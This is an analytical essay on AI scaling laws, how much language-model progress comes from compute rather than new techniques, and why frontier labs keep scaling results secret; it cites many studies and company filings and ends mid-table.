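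In 2026, a three-week trial in California between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made many of the company's early memos, emails and text messages public. Karen Hao (2026) said in an interview a few days later that it was good to see so much of what she had discovered laid out. She had a strong interest in claiming vindication, and her remark was general and didn't mention Foresight.

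The dispute with Musk has produced a little evidence about what OpenAI's founders first believed. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI has published, Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, told Musk that solving "concepts" would not be enough to produce AI, because other problems would remain. One email can't establish what the whole company thought, but this one suggests that Sutskever still expected to need several new ideas and that OpenAI's confidence in compute grew after its founding.

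Some readers thought Hao's article was unfair. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who had criticised OpenAI himself, wrote that it had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation to justify it. Others objected that hype, one of Hao's main criticisms of OpenAI, was common across the whole field. Even some defenders of the company conceded that an organisation called OpenAI should expect people to want openness from it. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, sided with Hao. The objections to the article were about tone and emphasis. They don't affect its account of Foresight, which is plausible and specific but relies on anonymous sources.

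### What OpenAI had said it would do

OpenAI had already said in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that it published most of its AI research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. Employees' pay depended on how well they followed the Charter, according to The Next Web's (2020) summary of Hao's article.

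The Charter gives safety and security as the reasons for publishing less, while Hao's sources gave competition. Hao's later book, *Empire of AI* (2025), says in the chapter *Gods and Demons* that the work on scaling laws began as a safety project. The same chapter says that people concerned with AI safety worried about "acceleration risk", the possibility that a discovery could push companies or countries into a faster and more dangerous race. A researcher with that worry would want to keep a promising scaling curve private, but so would an executive trying to stay ahead of Google, which makes the secrecy poor evidence for either motive.

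### What anyone could already read

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published a large study of scaling two years earlier. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how a neural network's error falls as its training data grows. It covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, the researchers divided the training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each.

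The error followed a power law in all four areas, once there was enough data for the model to do better than guessing. The slopes were very different, though. The last column below shows how much more data each task would need to halve its error if the line continued:

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
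| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting characters in text | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting words in text | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

(The last two rows use the loss and the others use error rates, so the comparison is rough.)

The study also found that better methods moved the line while barely changing its slope. Two quite different architectures for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a different optimizer lowered the line for predicting characters by about 5% but left it nearly parallel to the original. Hestness and colleagues had looked for a way to make the line steeper but found none. They wrote that new architectures often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended larger datasets and more computation as the lower-risk way to make progress.

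So by 2017 a reader could find both the power law and an argument for spending money on it. But the same paper might also have persuaded someone not to pursue language models. Language had the flattest slopes in the table, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. They had also trained their word models on at most 40% of a dataset of about a billion words, so a much larger project would have had to assume that the power law held well beyond the last measured point.

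The idea may have reached OpenAI through Dario Amodei, a more direct route than the published paper. He was the lead author of an earlier Baidu study, cited by Hestness and colleagues, which had shown the errors of a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, falling along a power law as the training data grew. He then moved to OpenAI, by way of Google, and was one of the researchers behind both *AI and compute* and the 2020 scaling paper.

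OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which Amodei wrote with Hernandez, estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems. They ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind announced in 2017. The compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

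This trend doesn't show how much a system improves with ten times the compute, which is what a scaling experiment measures. But OpenAI named compute, data and better algorithms as the three things that drive AI forward, and added that in many areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. So it had announced the general conclusion more than a year before it began to hide the measurements.

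### A formula published during the silence

The closest thing to OpenAI's results came out in September 2019, about two months into the silence by Hao's reckoning. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the size of the model and the amount of data together, and fitted one formula to the results. With N for parameters and D for data, its core is:

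error = a / D^α + b / N^β + c

The terms stand for the error from limited data, the error from limited model size and the error that always remains. The full version adds a correction for models so small that they can only guess. Two and a half years later, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with the same three kinds of terms to the Chinchilla runs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six sets of images and three of text, with 42 to 49 combinations of model size and amount of data for each. They also tried to forecast the errors of large runs from small ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they used only models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the images. The formula predicted the larger runs' errors with a mean deviation of 4.5%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia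 articles, the mean deviation was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

They even worked out how to divide a compute budget. If each model makes a fixed number of passes over its data, training compute grows in proportion to N × D. Finding the smallest N × D that reaches a given error leads to this condition:

α × a / D^α = β × b / N^β

If the two exponents are equal, the best plan is for the shortage of data and the shortage of parameters to add the same amount of error. If one shortage adds much more error, the lab is spending too much on the other resource. The same reasoning led to Chinchilla's rule in 2022, and it was publicly available four months before OpenAI published a different answer.

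But the experiments were tiny. The largest text collection had 100 million words, and the models trained on it ranged from about 10,000 to 41 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. Rosenfeld and colleagues also kept settings such as the learning rate the same at every size, which can distort the slope of a fitted curve. They acknowledged this limitation and left it to future work to find a rule for adjusting the settings.

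### What was left to hide

Kaplan and colleagues went much further. Their largest model had about 37 times as many parameters as the largest language model in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study. Their training text had about 160 times as many words as that study's, and was at least 40 times as much text as Hestness and colleagues had used for their word models. They studied the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, almost exclusively, and they fitted a separate power law for compute.

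This result was useful to a competitor because a power law that holds up to 100 million words might bend at a billion, and the only way to find out is to pay for the runs. OpenAI had paid for them and seen no bend. Three of the paper's researchers, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Amodei, later helped write *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) at Anthropic. It argues that predictable improvement and the appearance of useful abilities together drive the rapid development of large generative models.

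But the paper's most practical part, its advice to put most of any extra compute into a larger model, was also its weakest. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice in 2022. A rival who obtained the results in July 2019 would have learned that scaling was still working, but the advice would have led them to use compute rather wastefully.

The formula was partly public and partly wrong. Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's real advantage was its willingness to act on it. Branwen thinks DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by finding the right algorithms one at a time and scaling each when it was ready, while Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, preferred research with near-term practical uses. Both had the money, hardware and people to build something like GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Branwen quotes Sutskever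 making a similar point about neural networks in general, that the ideas already existed but the field had lacked the data, the compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

Branwen was judging the other labs from outside, just after GPT-3 had made OpenAI look right, so his judgment could be hindsight. But the compute figures support it. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's own subsidiary had trained more than two years earlier. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, although the trend OpenAI had published implied about ten doublings.

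Baidu's case shows even more clearly that knowing the power law was not enough to make a company bet on it. Baidu had the scaling curves in 2017, after paying for 50 years of GPU time to get them, and its researchers had written that the results showed the importance of more computation. But it did not go on to build a model like GPT-3.

OpenAI's conviction came partly from temperament, but it also had better evidence than anyone who had read only the public papers, and its situation made the bet easier. Branwen points out that OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose. It also needed a reason for investors to pay for computers. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. A curve showing how models would improve with more compute must have been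 useful in that position, although Hao does not report that OpenAI showed one to Microsoft.

OpenAI's most valuable secret was probably the combination of its measurements, which went further than anyone else's, and its decision to go ahead with scaling after seeing them. By the end of February 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had published the measurements, and Hao had reported that OpenAI sided almost entirely with those who thought the necessary techniques already existed and only needed to be scaled up and assembled. In a discussion of Hao's article on the forum Tildes, about three months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, one reader sympathized with the secrecy but thought it might be premature because OpenAI hadn't come up with anything that interesting yet.

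## How much progress comes from compute rather than secret techniques?

In 2019 OpenAI was mainly hiding what more compute would do for a known architecture. Labs also keep secret the techniques behind their compute multipliers. How much these techniques matter depends on how much of the improvement from one model to the next comes from technique rather than compute, and labs usually change both at once. Researchers have tried to separate the two by fitting statistical models to past results and by retraining small models without the newer techniques. Most of their estimates attribute more of the improvement to compute, but how much more depends heavily on their assumptions.

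### How fast the required compute falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same loss. It uses results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. About 231 of these had all the data the method needed: loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text.

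They started from Chinchilla's loss formula and replaced the actual parameters (N) and tokens (D) with "effective" ones that grow over time:

- effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)
- effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

If a is 0.5, for example, a billion parameters in 2021 do as much as 1.65 billion did in 2020. Ho and colleagues estimated a and b together with the formula's other constants. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that was good at predicting models left out of the fit. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, adding a and b gives a rate for compute.

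Better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute actually used for training grew about a million-fold. The two gains multiply, so they can be compared in powers of ten. Compute contributed six powers of ten and better methods 4.3, so compute accounts for about 58% of the total.

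The halving time is very uncertain. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a range of about 2 to 22 months, wider than the 5 to 14 in their first version. If the true figure is 22 months, nine years of better methods produced only a 30-fold gain, and compute's share rises to 80%. If it is two months, the gain was more than 10^16-fold, which is absurd. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest estimates, and they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some techniques may help only large models, so a tiny model using all of 2023's methods might not match a much larger old one.

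Most later estimates suggest faster progress but are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores instead of loss. From two families of Meta's Llama models, it estimates a four- to fivefold gain a year, with ranges that reach from about 1 to 10. It had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale. In a 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that the gain was about tenfold a year including post-training and better data, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50.

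### Taking the techniques out again

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer, the way the model keeps track of word order and several other parts. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the combined gain was the factor of 7.9 mentioned earlier. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

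Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training Transformers and LSTMs ranging from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM is an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. But the loss of a Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 fell at almost the same rate as a modern one's.

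They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Other techniques, whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' figure is a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, many small techniques or errors in the slopes.

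If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from two old ones whose benefits kept growing. A lab that invented nothing and only trained larger Transformers would have appeared to become more efficient every year, as long as researchers compared its models with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models trained on increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

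The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the figure of 352 comes from extending the trend over about five powers of ten. Over that range, a small error in the slope makes a big difference to the result. Still, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% up or down, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. Hardly anyone has studied how to tune LSTMs as they grow, so they might scale better with better settings. The optimizer studies showed that a badly tuned baseline can easily exaggerate a newer method's advantage.

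*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible explanation for the finding. Researchers may have found techniques that suit large runs because labs were building ever larger runs. In that case, the past pattern would be a poor guide to what researchers could find if compute stopped growing and they started looking for techniques that help at a fixed size.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may matter more than the model's design, at least in small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the newest data helped as much as 12 times the compute, and using the newest recipe helped as much as 3.7 times the compute. Both together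 gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate figures. According to the forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for everything that compute leaves unexplained, and much of that is better data. Labs can also keep their data methods secret.

### A regression on 809 models

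Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked about secret techniques directly. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They corrected the scores for guessing and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

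The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Using log-odds keeps the equation from predicting scores above 100%. The "period" term has one value for each of three release periods and captures progress that the whole field shares. The "developer" term has one value for each company and is the closest thing to a measure of that company's secret techniques. The remainder is the part of each model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

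Llama 2 70B, for example, scored about 30%. By the equation, the same model with ten times the compute would score 49%.

Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 gives the power of ten by which compute would have to be multiplied to have the same effect. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or about 7.5. Nvidia's and Microsoft's models were the most compute-efficient, at just over 60 times the level of a group of small developers, while DeepSeek's were at 2.3 times that level.

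Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. A company presumably knows its own secrets, so secrecy between companies cannot explain this gap. Some of it probably reflects specialisation, since a company may tune one model for general knowledge and another for something the exam does not cover. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap was 186 times. Errors in the compute figures also contribute to these gaps.

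Mertens and colleagues then split the improvement in the best available model, from Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, into the same parts. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%.

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

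The headline figure of 80 to 90% comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's score rather than the difference between models' scores. In this calculation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on the baseline from which the score is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers with a baseline score of 0.1%, which corresponds to about 10^18 FLOP. With a baseline of 10^21 FLOP, the shares would be about 62% and 84%.

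Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Mertens and colleagues calculated this with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. The unexplained remainder was larger, at 47%. Developers explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models were included. So compute dominates the comparison between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 largely because their compute differs by a factor of about 5,000. Technique matters much more between models of similar size.

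That fits what happened to small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and company techniques and shared progress contributed about equally. However, the usual count of training compute makes some of these models look more efficient than they are. A developer can train a small model on text written by a larger one, and the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what such synthetic data can do, which may help explain why Microsoft's models look so efficient.

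### How far the frontier result holds

Closed labs do not publish their compute, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, looks much too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI also estimates that the GPT-4.5 training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which no real run reaches, would perform only about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

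If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute and the slope stayed the same, compute would still explain most of the improvement, 2.1 of the 2.5 points of log-odds. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 models and found that compute remained the main driver at the frontier. But that version leaves out the largest closed models, which matter most here.

The slope is uncertain too. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.47. With the lower slope, compute explains about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and shared progress is equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. If GPT-4.5's compute was also a tenth of the assumed figure, compute explains only half of the improvement. The smaller sample has just 61 models and the margins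 of error for the two slopes overlap, so this does not refute the headline result, but it does show that "80 to 90%" is too precise.

The regression provides hardly any information about the companies with the most valuable secrets. OpenAI's developer term implies that it is about ten times as efficient as the small developers, but the margin of error runs from 0.2 to about 550 times, even if the slope is exactly right. The terms for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. Better data on closed models would help, but OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 did not include compute.

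An even harder problem is that technique and compute influence each other. A lab that finds a better method has more reason to pay for a large run, and investors have more reason to fund it. A regression then attributes some of the method's benefit to compute. Patel and Han point out that many advances in model design made very large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such a technique may do little for efficiency in a small test, but a lab without it could not carry out the large run.

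Ho and colleagues' estimate has a related weakness because their formula treats all labs as equally efficient at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Post-training makes compute's share of progress even harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues left post-training out. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they did not know how much compute such models use to answer a question. With those models included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with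 about ten times the training compute.

GPT-5 is a good counterexample to the idea that compute explains all progress. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each earlier generation of GPT, but not with GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Mertens and colleagues' sample ends before GPT-5's release. Ho thinks such gains probably come more from better data than from techniques that depend on scale.

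### The cost of finding a technique

Techniques are themselves partly a product of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their budgets for research and development between the final runs of released models and everything else:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
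| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to scaling experiments, other research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Outsiders don't know how much went to each, so OpenAI's 90% shouldn't all be counted as scaling experiments.

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI's total is less certain. It comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, and Epoch AI doubled the second figure because OpenAI was spreading the cost over several years. For all three companies, the cost of the final runs is an estimate based on the computation each model needed, the price of renting chips or, for GPT-4.5, the likely size of the cluster. The shares are of spending, not FLOP.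 Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller.

A lab seems to spend several times as much on working out what to train as on training it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many techniques look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so a lab with more chips can test more of them at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company used roughly half of its capacity for research and training in 2025. Some of the progress that a regression would attribute to OpenAI's better techniques therefore came from having more compute a year or two earlier.

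### What drove Gemini 4 Argon?

Labs know their own compute, so an account from inside one should be more informative than any outside estimate. In October 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon with a safety report that considered, among other things, whether AI was now speeding up AI research. The report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole.

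The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that Google tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up the work. Although AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to correct them.

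This is fairly weak evidence for the view that compute matters most. DeepMind was ruling out help from AI systems doing research, which leaves room for new techniques from human researchers, and "investment" pays for people and experiments as well as larger training runs. Six weeks later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains to AI that helps develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The interview also covered models newer than Argon, so both statements may be true. But a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and ambitious in a newspaper interview, and neither account divides the gain between compute and technique.

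### What a secret technique is worth

One way to value a technique is to ask how long a rival would need to make up for it with more compute. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives, a rival would need about six weeks to make up for one of Amodei's routine multipliers of 1.2, five months for a multiplier of 2, and 17 months for a multiplier of 10. Most individual secrets therefore give a lab only a short lead, but a rare large one, or a collection of small ones that work well together, could put it a year ahead. These leads last longer if rivals cannot keep buying more compute.

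The value of a secret technique also depends on how much compute its holder has. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a technique like the Transformer is worth a factor of 8 to someone training tiny models and several hundred to someone with a 2023 frontier budget, so a leak would help a large rival far more than a small one. But the two big gains in their table came from published techniques, the Transformer (Google, 2017) and Chinchilla's rule (DeepMind, 2022). Their method could hardly have found an unpublished technique, so this doesn't show that the gains from secret ones are small.

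Knowing which experiments to skip may be worth more than any single technique. If OpenAI spent $5 billion to arrive at final training runs costing about $500 million, a rival who knew exactly what to train could in principle match them for a tenth of the price. That is the largest possible saving, because the $5 billion also paid for synthetic data the rival might still need and for research towards later models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings at the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which should have been able to learn from the leaders and put more of their budgets into final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

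None of these studies measures the value of the kind of secret OpenAI kept in 2019. Knowing that a method will keep improving with scale doesn't make the method more efficient, so it adds nothing to a compute multiplier or a developer term. It gives a lab a reason to pay for a larger run, and the regression then attributes the whole improvement to compute. Compute can therefore explain most progress even if a scaling result is among the most valuable things a lab can know.

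## Why are scaling results kept private, and how long do the secrets last?

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the training hardware, compute and data, and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Its forecasts of GPT-4's loss were the main scaling result it disclosed.

### What the labs say

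Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time. GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models became more powerful.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it usually doesn't publish research that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. That policy would cover most scaling results. Anthropic also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

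By October 2026, Anthropic also had future shareholders to consider, because it had filed to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly. Both reasons for secrecy are therefore part of its legal duties.

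The filing also warns investors about theft. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic says hackers, foreign governments or its own staff could gain access to its models and other intellectual property. Someone might take a job there under a false identity, or outsiders might pressure an employee. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that the company might fail to keep key staff. These warnings cover much more than scaling results, and companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of. But a thief or a departing researcher could also take a lab's unpublished results.

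Google was more open for longer. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff cited by the newspaper described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. The Financial Times linked the change to Google's commercial plans and to investors' concern that it had lost its early lead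 to companies such as OpenAI.

### What a withheld result is worth

Suppose a lab plans a $1 billion training run and finds, through its experiments, a technique with a compute multiplier of 1.3. The lab can now get the same result with 1/1.3, or 77%, of the compute, so the run costs about $770 million. This saves the lab about $230 million, while a rival that doesn't know about the technique still pays the full $1 billion.

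In practice, the lab would probably spend the whole $1 billion on a better model. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a rival would need about two months to catch up.

The saving is proportional to the cost of the run. The same technique saves only $2.3 million on a $10 million run, so the labs with the largest budgets have the most to gain from finding such techniques.

Knowing which experiments failed is valuable too. If a lab tests ten promising techniques at $20 million each and only one works at large scale, a rival that learns which nine failed can save $180 million by skipping them, even if it never hears about the one that worked. Scientists in any field rarely publish lists of failed experiments, and AI labs have a financial reason not to.

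A lab's scaling curve can help a rival decide how much to spend on compute. If the curve flattens, the rival knows not to pay for the next tenfold increase, and if it stays straight, the rival has evidence to show investors.

### Why labs don't rely on patents

A patent is a poor way to protect a technique that gives a lab a two-month lead. The inventor must describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, and in return can stop others from using it for about 20 years. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after it is filed.

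Patents are also poorly suited to protecting scaling results. US courts don't allow patents on mathematical formulas or natural regularities as such, and a scaling law is arguably a bit of both. Even if a lab could patent a training technique, it would struggle to tell whether a rival was using it, because the training happens in the rival's own data centres. Google obtained a US patent on the original Transformer in 2019, yet the whole industry uses the architecture.

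Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to publish anything, and the protection has no fixed end date. It can cover failed experiments as well as successful ones. A lab has a legal reason to restrict access and require confidentiality agreements, because a court may refuse to protect a secret that the company treated carelessly.

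The main weakness of a trade secret is that anyone may discover the same thing independently or work it out from a lawfully obtained product. Even so, *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits because AI has few other forms of intellectual property protection and competition for engineers is fierce.

### Telling commercial motives from safety motives

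Secrecy alone rarely reveals a lab's motive, as was the case with OpenAI in 2019. The motive is easier to infer when commercial and safety concerns would lead to different decisions.

Labs may withhold a result because it is embarrassing, even if it is harmless. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises claims in the Financial Times report that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed relatively poorly. Publishing that work would hardly have sped up anyone's progress, so a fear of dangerous technology doesn't explain the decision. DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to interpret because a company that cared only about its market position might have been glad to publish it. Perhaps DeepMind worried that people would exploit the weaknesses, or perhaps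 it just wanted to avoid a quarrel.

A lab that cared mainly about safety would want its competitors to copy its methods for making models safer. But Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, say that very little is public about how frontier labs carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. That suggests a commercial motive for the secrecy, although a lab may be unable to describe its safety training in detail without revealing other parts of its recipe.

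DeepMind's six-month embargo also fits a competitive motive better than a safety one. A method that is too dangerous to publish now will probably still be dangerous in six months, but by then it may no longer give the company a lead. The delay could still slow the field a little.

How the lab uses the result also matters. A lab that launches a product based on a secret method shows every rival that the method works, which may be enough to start them looking for it. A lab worried mainly about a race would hesitate to release the product too. Anthropic's account of holding back Claude in 2022 is good evidence of a safety motive because the company gave up the chance to launch an early chatbot.

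Anthropic's position in 2026 is more complicated. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post in the AI newsletter thezvi, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. A company with that plan needs to make fast progress itself. It can still keep its methods private to slow down everyone else, but a company with no interest in safety would do that too.

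Some contracts protect a company's reputation more than its technology. In autumn 2026, British researchers at Google DeepMind protested against a clause that banned them for life from criticising Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. They feared that it could stop them from warning the public about risks. A confidentiality agreement can protect a training technique without such a ban. Google's contracts for new staff no longer include the restriction on former employees. Google hasn't changed existing contracts, but an executive told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

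### Could the leading labs disclose more?

Critics argue that secrecy harms the field more than it helps the labs. In The Next Web's article, the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation. The warning is unsurprising, since startups benefit from research that larger companies pay for and give away. There is also an economic argument for openness that doesn't depend on who makes it.

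A lab that publishes its technique still saves $230 million on its own run. It loses only its advantage over rivals who didn't know the technique, and that advantage may be small. Some rivals have too little compute to catch up even with the technique, and others may have already found it.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't close the gap by copying the leaders' innovations. Buck and Anders write that people at two rival labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, already knew about Chinchilla's scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If so, the paper was news mainly to companies and researchers who were less of a threat to DeepMind. Buck and Anders also doubt that the labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data.

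The argument is weaker when the rivals are equally rich. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all pay for enormous training runs, so a technique that one of them publishes could save the other two just as much. Suppose two such labs each find a different technique with a multiplier of 1.3, and the gains multiply fully:

| | Cost to lab A | Cost to lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | $770 million | $770 million |
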